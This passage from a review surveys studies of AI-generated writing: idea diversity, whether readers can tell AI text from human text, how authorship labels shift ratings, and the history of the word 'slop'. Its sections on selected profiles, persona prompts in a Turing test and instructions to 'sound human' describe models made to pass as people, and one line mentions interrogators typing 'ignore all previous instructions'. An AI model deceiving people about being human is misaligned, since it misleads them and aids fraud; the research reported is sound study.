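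However, the number of ideas barely rose. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of ideas, which would be four if four ideas were equally common. It rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the sorting model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted. People who ask for a startling metaphor may well get one, but many of their metaphors will be the same.

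Real users don't all send the same request. Deng and colleagues argue that people's ideas vary as a group because each person knows a different small part of the world, while a model averages over everybody. A birdwatcher, for example, might propose a hiking app based on migration routes. To restore this variety, the researchers told the model to answer as a different ordinary person in each session. This made the sessions differ more from one another, but the model then tended to repeat itself within each session. They corrected this by having the model write short titles, make them more distinct, and then write out the ideas. With both steps, the model's ideas for fitness products were more varied than those of human participants, on a measure that sorts ideas by content instead of using embeddings. The main tests used GPT-4o, and the researchers repeated them with newer models, including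 GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found the opposite for writing. The study gave models personas with the same backgrounds as its human writers, but every collection of AI texts was less varied than every collection of human ones, including texts by people who had used AI for ideas. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a point, but it made the texts less fluent, and they never became as varied as the human ones. The two results may differ because a product idea is only a few words that a researcher can categorize, whereas a longer text reveals more of a model's habits. The studies also used different measures, and embeddings can overstate how similar a model's texts are.

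Neither experiment involved ordinary people using chatbots as they pleased. The light users in the money and happiness study did use the model as they pleased. They asked it for information or advice and did most of the writing themselves, and their essays were about as varied as those of people without AI.

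## Experiments in which readers guess who wrote a text

Word counts and embeddings compare thousands of texts at once, while someone reading a dating profile has only that profile and their beliefs about how AI writes. Researchers have tested how well people can tell the difference by showing them human and AI texts and asking who wrote each one. Readers' accuracy ranges from slightly worse than guessing to almost perfect.

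### Profiles picked to seem human

Jakesch and colleagues called some AI text "more human than human" based on six experiments in which 4,600 people judged online profiles. They collected real profiles by Airbnb hosts, freelancers and dating site users, then trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two models older than ChatGPT, to write similar ones. AI had written half of the profiles each participant read. A typical participant spent about 14 seconds on each profile.

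In the three main experiments, readers guessed correctly 52.2% of the time for hosts' profiles and between 50.3% and 51.6% of the time for dating and freelancers' profiles. Some readers of dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, on top of $1.40 in pay, by getting at least 9 out of 12 right. Some readers of freelancers' profiles learned after each guess whether it was correct. Neither the bonus nor the feedback improved accuracy.

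Their guesses weren't random, though. Readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some ideas about AI writing, and many of those ideas must have been wrong. The researchers identified them by comparing the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that were really more common in AI profiles:

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it was really a sign of |
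|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions | A person | AI |
| "I" and "my", or mentions of family | A person | Neither |

The useful and misleading cues roughly cancelled each other out. A rule based only on nonsense and repetition, as labelled by a separate group of people, would have been right 58.8% of the time.

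Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether software could use these beliefs to fool readers. They trained a program on the readers' judgments to predict which profiles people would take for human, had the models write many new profiles, and kept the highest-scoring 20%. New readers judged these to be human-written 14 percentage points more often than profiles people had written. Unselected profiles from the same models did no better than the human ones, so the whole advantage came from the selection. The human profiles weren't selected this way, and the top 20% of them might have done just as well. The result shows that someone who knows what readers look for can fool them, not that AI text in general seems more human than human writing.

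### Imitations of famous poets

Porter and Machery (2024) got a similar result for poetry without selecting the AI texts. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer and William Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath, and the first five poems that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 participants judged the ten poems for one poet, and 46.6% of the 16,340 judgements were right. Since everyone read five poems of each kind, this means they judged ChatGPT's poems human about seven percentage points more often than the poets' own. The five poems that participants least often judged human were all by real poets.

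When participants explained their verdicts, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense and 29 times that one of ChatGPT's didn't. Porter and Machery think that inexperienced readers liked ChatGPT's poems better because the subject of each was obvious. Since these readers expected to prefer human poetry, they took their enjoyment as a sign that a person had written the poem. While 89% of ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the poets', some readers may also have assumed that AI is bad at rhyme.

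These readers knew little about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year at most, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they were judging. The researchers also left out each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used, so few readers would have recognised a poem. Someone who has never read Chaucer can't say whether a poem sounds like him, and may find a real one strange because it is more than 600 years old. The experiment therefore measures how well ChatGPT's verse fits the public's idea of what a person would write, not how well it imitates Chaucer. Readers with more experience of poetry were no more accurate, but the study had so few of them that this is weak evidence about scholars or poets.

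### Writers who try to sound human

The people who wrote the profiles and poems had no reason to prove that they were human. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues suspected in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) that such comparisons were unfair to people. They asked 530 people to write advice to a friend with relationship trouble, such as a partner of 20 years who had cheated, and gave GPT-4 the same task. In about half of the cases, they told the writer, human or machine, that readers would try to guess the source and that the goal was to come across as human. Another 428 people then rated the texts from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human).

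The instruction raised the ratings of GPT-4's advice by 39.3% and left those of human advice almost unchanged. Across both versions of the task, readers still rated human advice as more human on average, at 3.46 against 2.75. The instruction lowered the AUROC of their ratings for telling the two apart from 0.83 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A single reader would probably do worse, because these figures use the average rating from about three readers per text.

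It isn't clear why people couldn't make themselves sound more human, but they may not know what readers look for. In a later round, 60% said they had tried to see things from the friend's point of view, and their strategies didn't depend on which instructions they had received. Asking them to avoid sounding like AI, in case the first instruction had confused them, didn't help either, though it worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The writers also had no incentive beyond the instruction, since they earned the same fee whether or not readers believed them. A freelancer who might lose a client over a suspicion of AI use would probably try harder.

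When writers only had to describe the friend's relationship, the instruction to sound human had no significant effect, and readers found the two sources harder to tell apart even without it (0.60). When Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to express empathy, readers found its advice more empathetic but less human. The researchers had thought that empathy might be what makes advice sound human.

GPT-4's ordinary advice was much easier to recognise as AI-written than the profiles by GPT-3, even though GPT-4 is the more capable model. One likely reason is that Jakesch and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on the kind of profile it had to write, while GPT-4 answered in its usual assistant style.

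### Conversations with a stranger

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 284 participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator chatted with both partners at once for five minutes on a split screen, and the human partner also tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. Random guessing would identify the machine half the time.

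The results depended heavily on the prompt. The plain prompt gave the model the rules, some recent news and the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. The other prompt added the persona of a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The persona uses some slang, leaves out apostrophes and final full stops, and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. GPT-4o, which had only the plain prompt, won 21% of its games. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23%, partly because some interrogators thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

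Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the model's wins, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But a trick can make a model seem more human than a person if interrogators trust the wrong signs, as readers did with the selected profiles. A five-word reply with no apostrophes also gives them very little evidence. The researchers chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so people found out by experiment what convinces interrogators and told the model to do it. The result is no less important for anyone worried about fraud, since a fraudster can do the same.

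Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. Those who said something bizarre, or told a partner to ignore all previous instructions, guessed correctly more often. So did those who noticed that one partner didn't know something any AI should know. Neither age nor frequent chatbot use consistently affected accuracy.

People who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. Both results could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites another test using ten years of one volunteer's messages, in which the imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew the volunteer.

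### Readers who work with AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found the clearest exception to readers' poor record. They took articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a model write an article from each one's headline and subtitle. They started with five freelancers. The four who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, identified 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI-generated. They were still fairly confident, at about 4 out of 5.

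One of the first five readers, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then hired four more people who regularly used AI for writing. On the same 60 articles, this reader and the four new ones caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3–4% of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were correct.

The five readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles, each half human and half AI. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one set, from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing in another, and from OpenAI's o1-pro in the last two. For the final set, the researchers asked the readers what clues they used and told o1-pro to avoid them. Across all five sets, 300 articles in total, the majority was wrong once, when it mistook for human work an o1-pro article written without that instruction.

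Individually, the readers caught an average of about 87% of the AI articles across the five sets. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of the five readers would be right about 98% of the time, so much of the group's near-perfect score comes from majority voting. One reader caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid the clues. That reader had come to rely on contractions and slang as signs of a human author, much like the readers of the profiles.

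The readers had to explain every verdict, and these were the most common kinds of clue:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the readers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | AI favours words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | AI lists things in threes and says "it's not just this, it's this" |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | AI makes few mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | AI avoids risk and rarely surprises |
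| Quotations | 22.3% | Everyone AI quotes speaks in the same way |
| Clarity | 19.5% | AI explains too much |

The inexperienced readers used some of the same categories of clues but misjudged them. They suspected any fancy word, while the experienced readers knew which fancy words AI overuses. They thought that people write more correctly than AI, and they took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, though most news stories have a neutral tone. Even the experienced readers sometimes judged a human-written article to be AI-generated because it contained the word "crucial".

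Five people are too few to show how common this skill is. The articles were professionally edited journalism, so the results may not carry over to student essays or emails. The models dated from 2024, so the score is weak evidence of how the same readers would do with the models of late 2026. It does show that the articles contained clues that the other four freelancers missed when they read the same 60 articles.

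Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to give readers the same advantage. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of this research, lists eight spine surgeons who couldn't tell AI-written application statements from human ones, and 45 mental health clinicians who couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice. In another study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. The sample of surgeons is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because AI can supply what a surgeon expects in a good application, whereas the freelancers knew how AI tends to write.

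### Length and feedback

Short texts are hard to judge even for readers who know what to look for, because they contain fewer clues. Suppose a model uses some telltale phrase once every 500 words on average, scattered at random. A 75-word profile would contain it about 14% of the time, and an 800-word article about 80% of the time. The profiles in the study by Jakesch and colleagues were mostly under 90 words, so they offered few clues. But inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues did badly even with whole articles, so length alone isn't enough.

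Feedback also helps readers tell AI text from human text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was the human author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Readers who weren't told the answers until the end picked the human passage 55.4% of the time. Those who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, and they improved as they went along.

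Readers in both groups tended to think that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. This habit was weaker, but still present, among those who got feedback. Without feedback, readers who were completely certain were wrong more than half the time. Some readers in this group got almost every answer wrong, which rarely happens by random guessing, so they had some ability to tell the passages apart but had the labels reversed.

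Feedback had not helped the readers of freelancers' profiles, and the difference probably lies in the texts. In the Czech study, readers saw the two passages side by side, and GPT-4o wrote with its randomness turned off, which encourages repetition. In one example, a mushroom expert says that he loves mushrooms, then that he loves their smell, shape and colours, then that he loves how they grow in the forest and hide under leaves. Once readers are told which passage in such a pair is AI-generated, they know what to look for next time. The GPT-3 profiles had fewer such patterns to learn. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* also lists text length and how sophisticated the model is among the things that affect readers' accuracy.

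Readers can get worse at guessing who wrote a text when they judge many in a row. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news passages written by people and by six models, including GPT-4o, and rated the two kinds almost identically. After about 30 passages, their accuracy fell and they answered "fake" more often.

### What readers miss

Readers may fail to tell AI text from human text because the two are alike, or because they differ in ways that readers don't use. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) investigated both possibilities for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. Some were asked to pick the AI answer and others the human one. The researchers used only correct answers, so that readers couldn't identify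 the AI by its errors.

The researchers measured readers' accuracy using d′ ("d-prime"), where 0 is guessing and 1 means being right roughly 70% of the time. With GPT-4's answers, readers scored 1.36 when looking for the AI and 1.10 when looking for the person. With GPT-5's answers, they scored 0.77 and 0.27. A simple classifier that used 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. The answers had become somewhat more alike, but most of the difference remained, and readers had become much worse at using it. Part of the change may come from the human answers, because the researchers collected new ones for the second comparison.

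Readers' beliefs were also out of date. Length had been a good clue with GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but readers still relied on length. They paid little attention to typos, which were still a good sign of a human writer, or to dense punctuation, which had become a sign of AI. Frequent chatbot users had switched to the better clues, at least when their task was to find the AI answer. But chatbot use made no consistent difference in the Turing test, perhaps because the habits that users know are less visible when a model imitates a teenager.

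AI can now read these differences better than most people. When GPT-5 judged the same pairs of answers, it scored about 2 on both tasks. GPT-4, tested on a separate set of pairs, had picked the wrong answer as the human one more often than not. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can now tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text from that text alone. But GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. For example, its explanations described detail as a sign of AI, but its choices showed that it treated detail as a sign of a person. A teacher who asked it why an essay looked AI-written could therefore get a correct verdict but have to give the student a wrong reason for it.

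## Experiments in which readers rate the writing

Readers can say whether they liked a story even if they can't tell who wrote it, and in many experiments researchers ask only that. But a rating depends on both the words and what the reader believes about the author. The label effect is the change in ratings when researchers tell readers that a person or an AI wrote the text, and it can be large enough to reverse a result.

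### Separating the text from its label

Researchers can separate the two influences by lying to half of their readers. Some participants read a human text and others an AI text. Within each group, half hear that a person wrote it and half hear that AI did. This two-by-two design produces four averages. Suppose readers rate short stories from 1 to 7 and give these scores, which are invented:

| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that AI wrote it |
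|---|---|---|
| AI stories | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Human stories | 5.1 | 4.5 |

In each column, the AI stories score 0.3 higher, so these readers like them better. In each row, readers rate the same stories 0.6 lower when they think AI wrote them. A researcher who labelled every story truthfully would get only two of the four numbers, 5.1 for the human stories and 4.8 for the AI ones, and would wrongly conclude that readers liked the human stories better.

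The AI label may also lower the ratings of one kind of story more than the other. If it lowered ratings by 0.9 for AI stories and only 0.3 for human ones, a likely explanation would be that readers who expect AI writing start to notice its habits. Statisticians call this difference in the label's effect an interaction, and a researcher needs all four groups to detect it.

Zhu and others tried something similar with pairs of texts. In Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 405B rephrased Wikipedia introductions, summarised news articles and argued for opinions, with 200 items for each task. Paid online workers then chose between each AI text and a human one. Some workers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw labels that the researchers had swapped. The human text won this share of the choices:

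| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| Summary | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Persuasion | 49% | 64% | 32% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts. True labels raised the human text's share of choices by about 15 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22 points. With 200 items per task, a few odd texts can't have decided the result. But the tasks somewhat favored the models. The researchers asked the models to make the introductions more readable, then asked the workers which version was more readable. The AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, which left more room for the relevant information the workers were looking for. The workers also saw both labels side by side. A label can easily decide the choice between two nearly tied texts, so the label effect might be smaller for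 someone reading a single text.

A simpler kind of experiment uses only AI text and changes only the label. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes five such experiments with poems and stories by ChatGPT. The researchers varied the narrator (first or third person), the emotional tone, and whether the characters were people, aliens, animals or robots. Readers consistently gave lower ratings when they thought a machine was the author, and none of these changes reliably reduced the difference. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found an exception for science fiction. In their first experiment, with 325 readers, an AI label made a piece of contemporary fiction less absorbing. In the second, with 489 readers, the label had the same effect on contemporary fiction but not on science fiction, perhaps because a machine seems a more suitable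 author for a story about the future.

Zhu and colleagues call the label effect a bias. The word fits their rephrasing task, because who wrote a paragraph doesn't affect how readable it is. It fits less well when readers rate how moving a poem is, because a reader who learns that nobody was grieving can find a poem about grief less moving without misjudging its words.

### Six stories and many readers

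The most widely reported paper of this kind is *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In the first of its three studies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. In the preprint, this study had 1,498 participants.

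Half of the participants were told that a person had written their story, and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) puts the AI stories' advantage at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed were human, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The invented table shows the same pattern.

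In the other two studies, about 900 people read a human story and an AI story and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

The weak point is the number of stories. With 1,682 readers, the study can measure precisely how much people like these six stories. But we can learn little about human and AI fiction in general from three examples of each, however many people rate them.

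By a rough calculation, adding stories reduces error much more than adding readers. Suppose the average ratings of different stories by the same kind of author have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual readers' ratings of one story have a standard deviation of 1.2. With three stories of each kind, the measured gap between human and AI stories would typically be off by 0.41 points, whether there were 1,682 readers or a million. With 15 stories of each kind and only 300 readers, the typical error would fall to 0.23.

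This problem matters less for the label effect because each story appeared under both labels, so any peculiarity of a story raised or lowered both of its ratings. The study is therefore better evidence that an AI label lowers a story's rating than that readers prefer AI-written stories.

An earlier study of stories, published by Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu in the Journal of Communication in September 2024, had the opposite result. They had ChatGPT write three narratives from descriptions in published studies and compared them with human versions, swapping some of the authorship labels. More than 2,000 people took part, according to Down To Earth, which republished the researchers' own article. In three experiments, readers generally found the human stories more absorbing, whichever label they carried.

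Chu and Liu measured transportation, the feeling of being so caught up in a story that you forget where you are, and counterarguing, which means picking the story apart as you read. According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), the AI stories were about as persuasive as the human ones but not as good at transporting readers. People also gave low ratings to any story they thought was by AI. Both studies found a label effect, but their results differed on which stories were more absorbing.

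Different versions of ChatGPT may explain part of the disagreement, and so could the choice of stories, since each team used only three by ChatGPT. In another version of their article, in Macau Daily Times, the researchers report that the AI stories had longer sentences and paragraphs, while the human ones varied more in style. They suggest that asking a model for more varied styles might improve its stories.

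An even smaller experiment, Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without knowing who had written them. The AI stories had slightly higher average ratings, and more people preferred them. One story can't represent Moravia's work, let alone human fiction, and with only 20 readers, chance could have had a large effect on the result. Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, used a better design for a small group. They had 58 people with a background in creative writing rank different endings to 25 Japanese stories, so no single story could decide the outcome.

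### Very short stories by well-known authors

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog in August 2025. He and three other novelists, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, each wrote a very short story. The four have sold around 15 million books between them. Lawrence had ChatGPT write four more stories, asking, for example, for a 350-word fantasy on the theme of a demon, in a modern setting and a more literary style. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* identifies the model as ChatGPT 5. Visitors read all eight stories, guessed who had written each one and rated them.

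Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reports that the AI stories scored higher on average and that the highest-rated story was also by AI. The majority was right about the authorship of three stories and wrong about three, and the other two votes were too close to call. One of the novelists also took the test, got four of five guesses wrong, and chose two AI stories as the best.

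Lawrence ran a similar test two years earlier, and the human authors did better overall. Six of the eight stories in that test scored three stars or less, while five of the eight in the 2025 test scored at least three. He warns that neither test was scientifically rigorous.

The readers chose to take part, most presumably because they like Lawrence's novels. Lawrence thinks novel readers tend to give short stories low marks, whoever writes them. About 3,000 people guessed the authorship of the first story, but only 1,129 rated the eighth, so the stories didn't all have the same readers, and those who kept going may have been the ones enjoying themselves. The objection about using few stories also applies, since there were only four by AI and four by humans.

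The human authors usually write long series, and Lawrence says such short pieces are not their strength. One commenter who writes a lot of very short fiction wondered how the AI would have done against people with more practice. Lawrence defends the length by arguing that a test is most informative near the point where one side starts to fail. He is certain that human authors would win every time with 20,000-word novellas, because AI writing falls apart as it gets longer. He didn't test this, and he couldn't have persuaded busy authors to write the novellas or enough people to read eight of them.

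### Research abstracts

Fiction is a hard case because people want different things from it, whereas readers of a scientific abstract mostly want to know what the paper found. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to compare three versions of the same paper's abstract: the original, the original edited by a language model, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. The 150 papers used were from October 2019 to October 2022, before ChatGPT, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small. Half of the readers knew which version was which, and the other half had to guess.

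The readers couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident that they could. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest. Condensing a whole paper may well have been hard for a small model, and a better one might not come last. The edited abstracts also had an advantage because the researchers gave the model guidelines for a good abstract, including a length of 150 to 200 words, which the original authors hadn't necessarily followed.

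Readers' beliefs about who wrote an abstract also affected how they rated its clarity, completeness and credibility. This is hard to interpret in the half that had to guess, because a reader may mark an abstract down for seeming to be by AI, or decide that it is by AI because it is bad. *Bot or not* avoids this problem by assigning the labels at random. *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also separates the true source of a text from the source readers believe it has. Its participants judged justifications for moral and other choices, and overall showed no preference for agreeing with people or models.

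The human abstracts were also slightly more uniform than the other two kinds, whereas studies of essays and stories have mostly found the reverse. The likely reason is that abstracts follow a convention, with the problem, method and result in a fixed order.

### Expert readers, and models trained on one author

Most of the raters so far were members of the public, and most of the AI text came from ordinary chatbots. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, varied both. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what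 the new passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

For 30 living authors, the researchers prepared a second kind of AI text. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of GPT-4o, one per author, to produce each passage from its description. They left the original passages on which the writing tasks were based out of the training data, and checked that the models weren't copying.

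The same 28 writers judged the pairs without labels, though never their own work, and so did 516 college-educated readers whom the researchers recruited online. One question was which passage was better written. The other was which better captured the author's style, and for this the readers also saw the real passage. The AI text won this share of the choices:

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
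|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The original paper mostly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The MFA writers' 74%, for example, appears as an odds ratio of 8.16. Odds of 74 to 26 are about 2.85 to 1, but the paper divides them by the matching odds for the human text, 1 to 2.85, which squares the figure to about 8.1. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore doesn't mean that the AI text won eight times out of nine. The first column of percentages in the table reverses this calculation.

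*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which has the same 28 expert judges but 131 lay judges, reports a sharper reversal. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only instructions, and AI writing in 62% after the further training. These figures probably differ from those in the table because they were counted differently. The 82.7% equals 124 of the 150 pairs, so it seems to be based on the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair.

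Experts did not prefer ordinary AI text to human writing, but readers did prefer the AI writing in the other three combinations of reader and text. Dhillon says in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that he was most surprised by how much the outcome depended on how the researchers used the models. Giving a model extra training on one author and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, though a person would still have had to turn those words into a book.

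The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the first verdicts on quality, it was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. After the further training, it was 0.67 and 0.12. The general readers' preference for AI was therefore an average across people with very different tastes. That average might matter to a publisher selling to all of them, but it gives little idea of what any one reader will like.

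The training worked mainly by removing habits that experts disliked. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages written from instructions alone, but only 3% of those written by the further-trained models. Before the training, the more likely Pangram rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the experts liked it. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of this link. General readers hardly penalised the passages that Pangram rated as likely to be AI-written.

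Several features of the experiment favoured the AI. The writers were imitating someone else's voice from 20 samples, while each trained model had learned from an author's complete works. A writer's own fiction might be better than their imitation of Rushdie. The writers and models both received a detailed summary of a real author's passage, so neither had to invent what happened. The experiment therefore measures how well they turn a plan into prose, but many readers value a story for its plan. The passages were also short, and the trained models contributed only one for each author, although the total of 30 is ten times the number of AI stories in *Bot or not*.

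The ordinary models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better against the MFA writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. Like Lawrence's readers, the quiz takers had chosen to take part. Chakrabarty and colleagues' own experiment was blind throughout, and they say it can't show whether readers would have the same preference if the passages were labeled as human or AI.

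### What a preference measures

"Preferred" covers several different judgements in these studies. Zhu and colleagues asked which paragraph was more readable, Sears and Weisberg asked about quality and absorption, and Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which passage was better written. A clear instruction leaflet could be preferred for its readability but not for its quality, how absorbing it is or how well it is written.

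Chakrabarty and Dhillon looked at the reasons judges gave. General readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that one passage was easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they rarely explained what produced it. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, how much of a character's inner life the passage revealed, and whether the imagery and syntax served the meaning. The two groups answered the same question by different standards, so their disagreement doesn't show that either group read carelessly.

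Ease of reading may explain much of the general preference for AI. Weisberg has said that the AI stories in her study usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories let readers infer them. The comparisons of AI text with published stories and with famous poets' verse also suggest this explanation. Holloway notes in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that most speculation about *Bot or not* has offered the same one. A direct test would be to edit human stories to make their themes explicit and see whether readers rate them higher.

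Transportation is better described as a measure of enjoyment, and the results conflict. Readers were more absorbed by the human stories in Chu and Liu's study, but by the AI stories in Sears and Weisberg's. Chu and Liu's AI stories were logical and coherent, but readers still kept more distance from them, so a story can be easy to read without being absorbing.

Literary merit is the hardest quality to measure because only trained readers can judge it, and training shapes their taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's history of American writing programmes, which describes how the programmes' slogan shifted from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. A panel from 1950 might have ranked the same passages differently. The high agreement among the MFA writers could mean that they recognised good writing, or that they had learned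 similar preferences at similar schools. Judges from other traditions, such as crime novelists or editors outside the United States, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred some AI passages. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to recognise good AI writing. Some questioned their criteria, and some decided that the value of writing depends more on the process and intention behind it than on how it reads. Learning that they had chosen a machine's work over a colleague's gave the writers a motive to revise their criteria. But several also wanted publishers to disclose AI use, which suggests that authorship mattered to them separately from quality.

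The economist Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They told half of about 650 Americans that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Participants read and rated the first half of the story, and the researchers measured how much time and money they would spend on it. Abel and Johnson report on WordDisk that people said they preferred human work but spent the same whether they were told the author was AI or Brown. The experiment used only one story, and some participants may have paid to find out how it ended.

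## What slop means and whether judges agree on it

The readers in those experiments answered researchers' questions, such as which passage was better written. Outside experiments, people who dislike AI text often call it slop. Whether a text is slop is hard to test because people use the word to complain not only about the text but also about the person who posted it and the website that showed it to them.

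### How the word came to mean AI output

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the forum 4chan and traced the word's use as an insult back to February 2010. Users there applied it to films and other entertainment that they thought lazy and all alike. They later applied it to AI images, after the release of image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

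In *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) collected early examples of "slop" in its AI sense. In Rolling Stone on 27 January 2024, Robert Evans explained "synthetic information" as "the fancy term for AI-generated slop". On 6 May a Twitter user called deepfates predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison endorsed the idea on his blog. By June he had told The New York Times (2024) that people needed a short way to say that an article wasn't worth reading.

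Oxford shortlisted "slop" for its 2024 word of the year, citing a 332% rise in use. Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in June 2025, and Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December. The Economist also chose it, as Axios reported in *"Slop" to the top* (2025).

### What the definitions require

Cambridge defines slop as online content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Merriam-Webster adds that it is usually produced in quantity. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) quotes Oxford's definition, which also says that people often find the material unwanted.

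Willison's blog defines slop on its "slop" tag page as AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", whatever its quality. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), he calls it rude to share AI output that nobody has checked.

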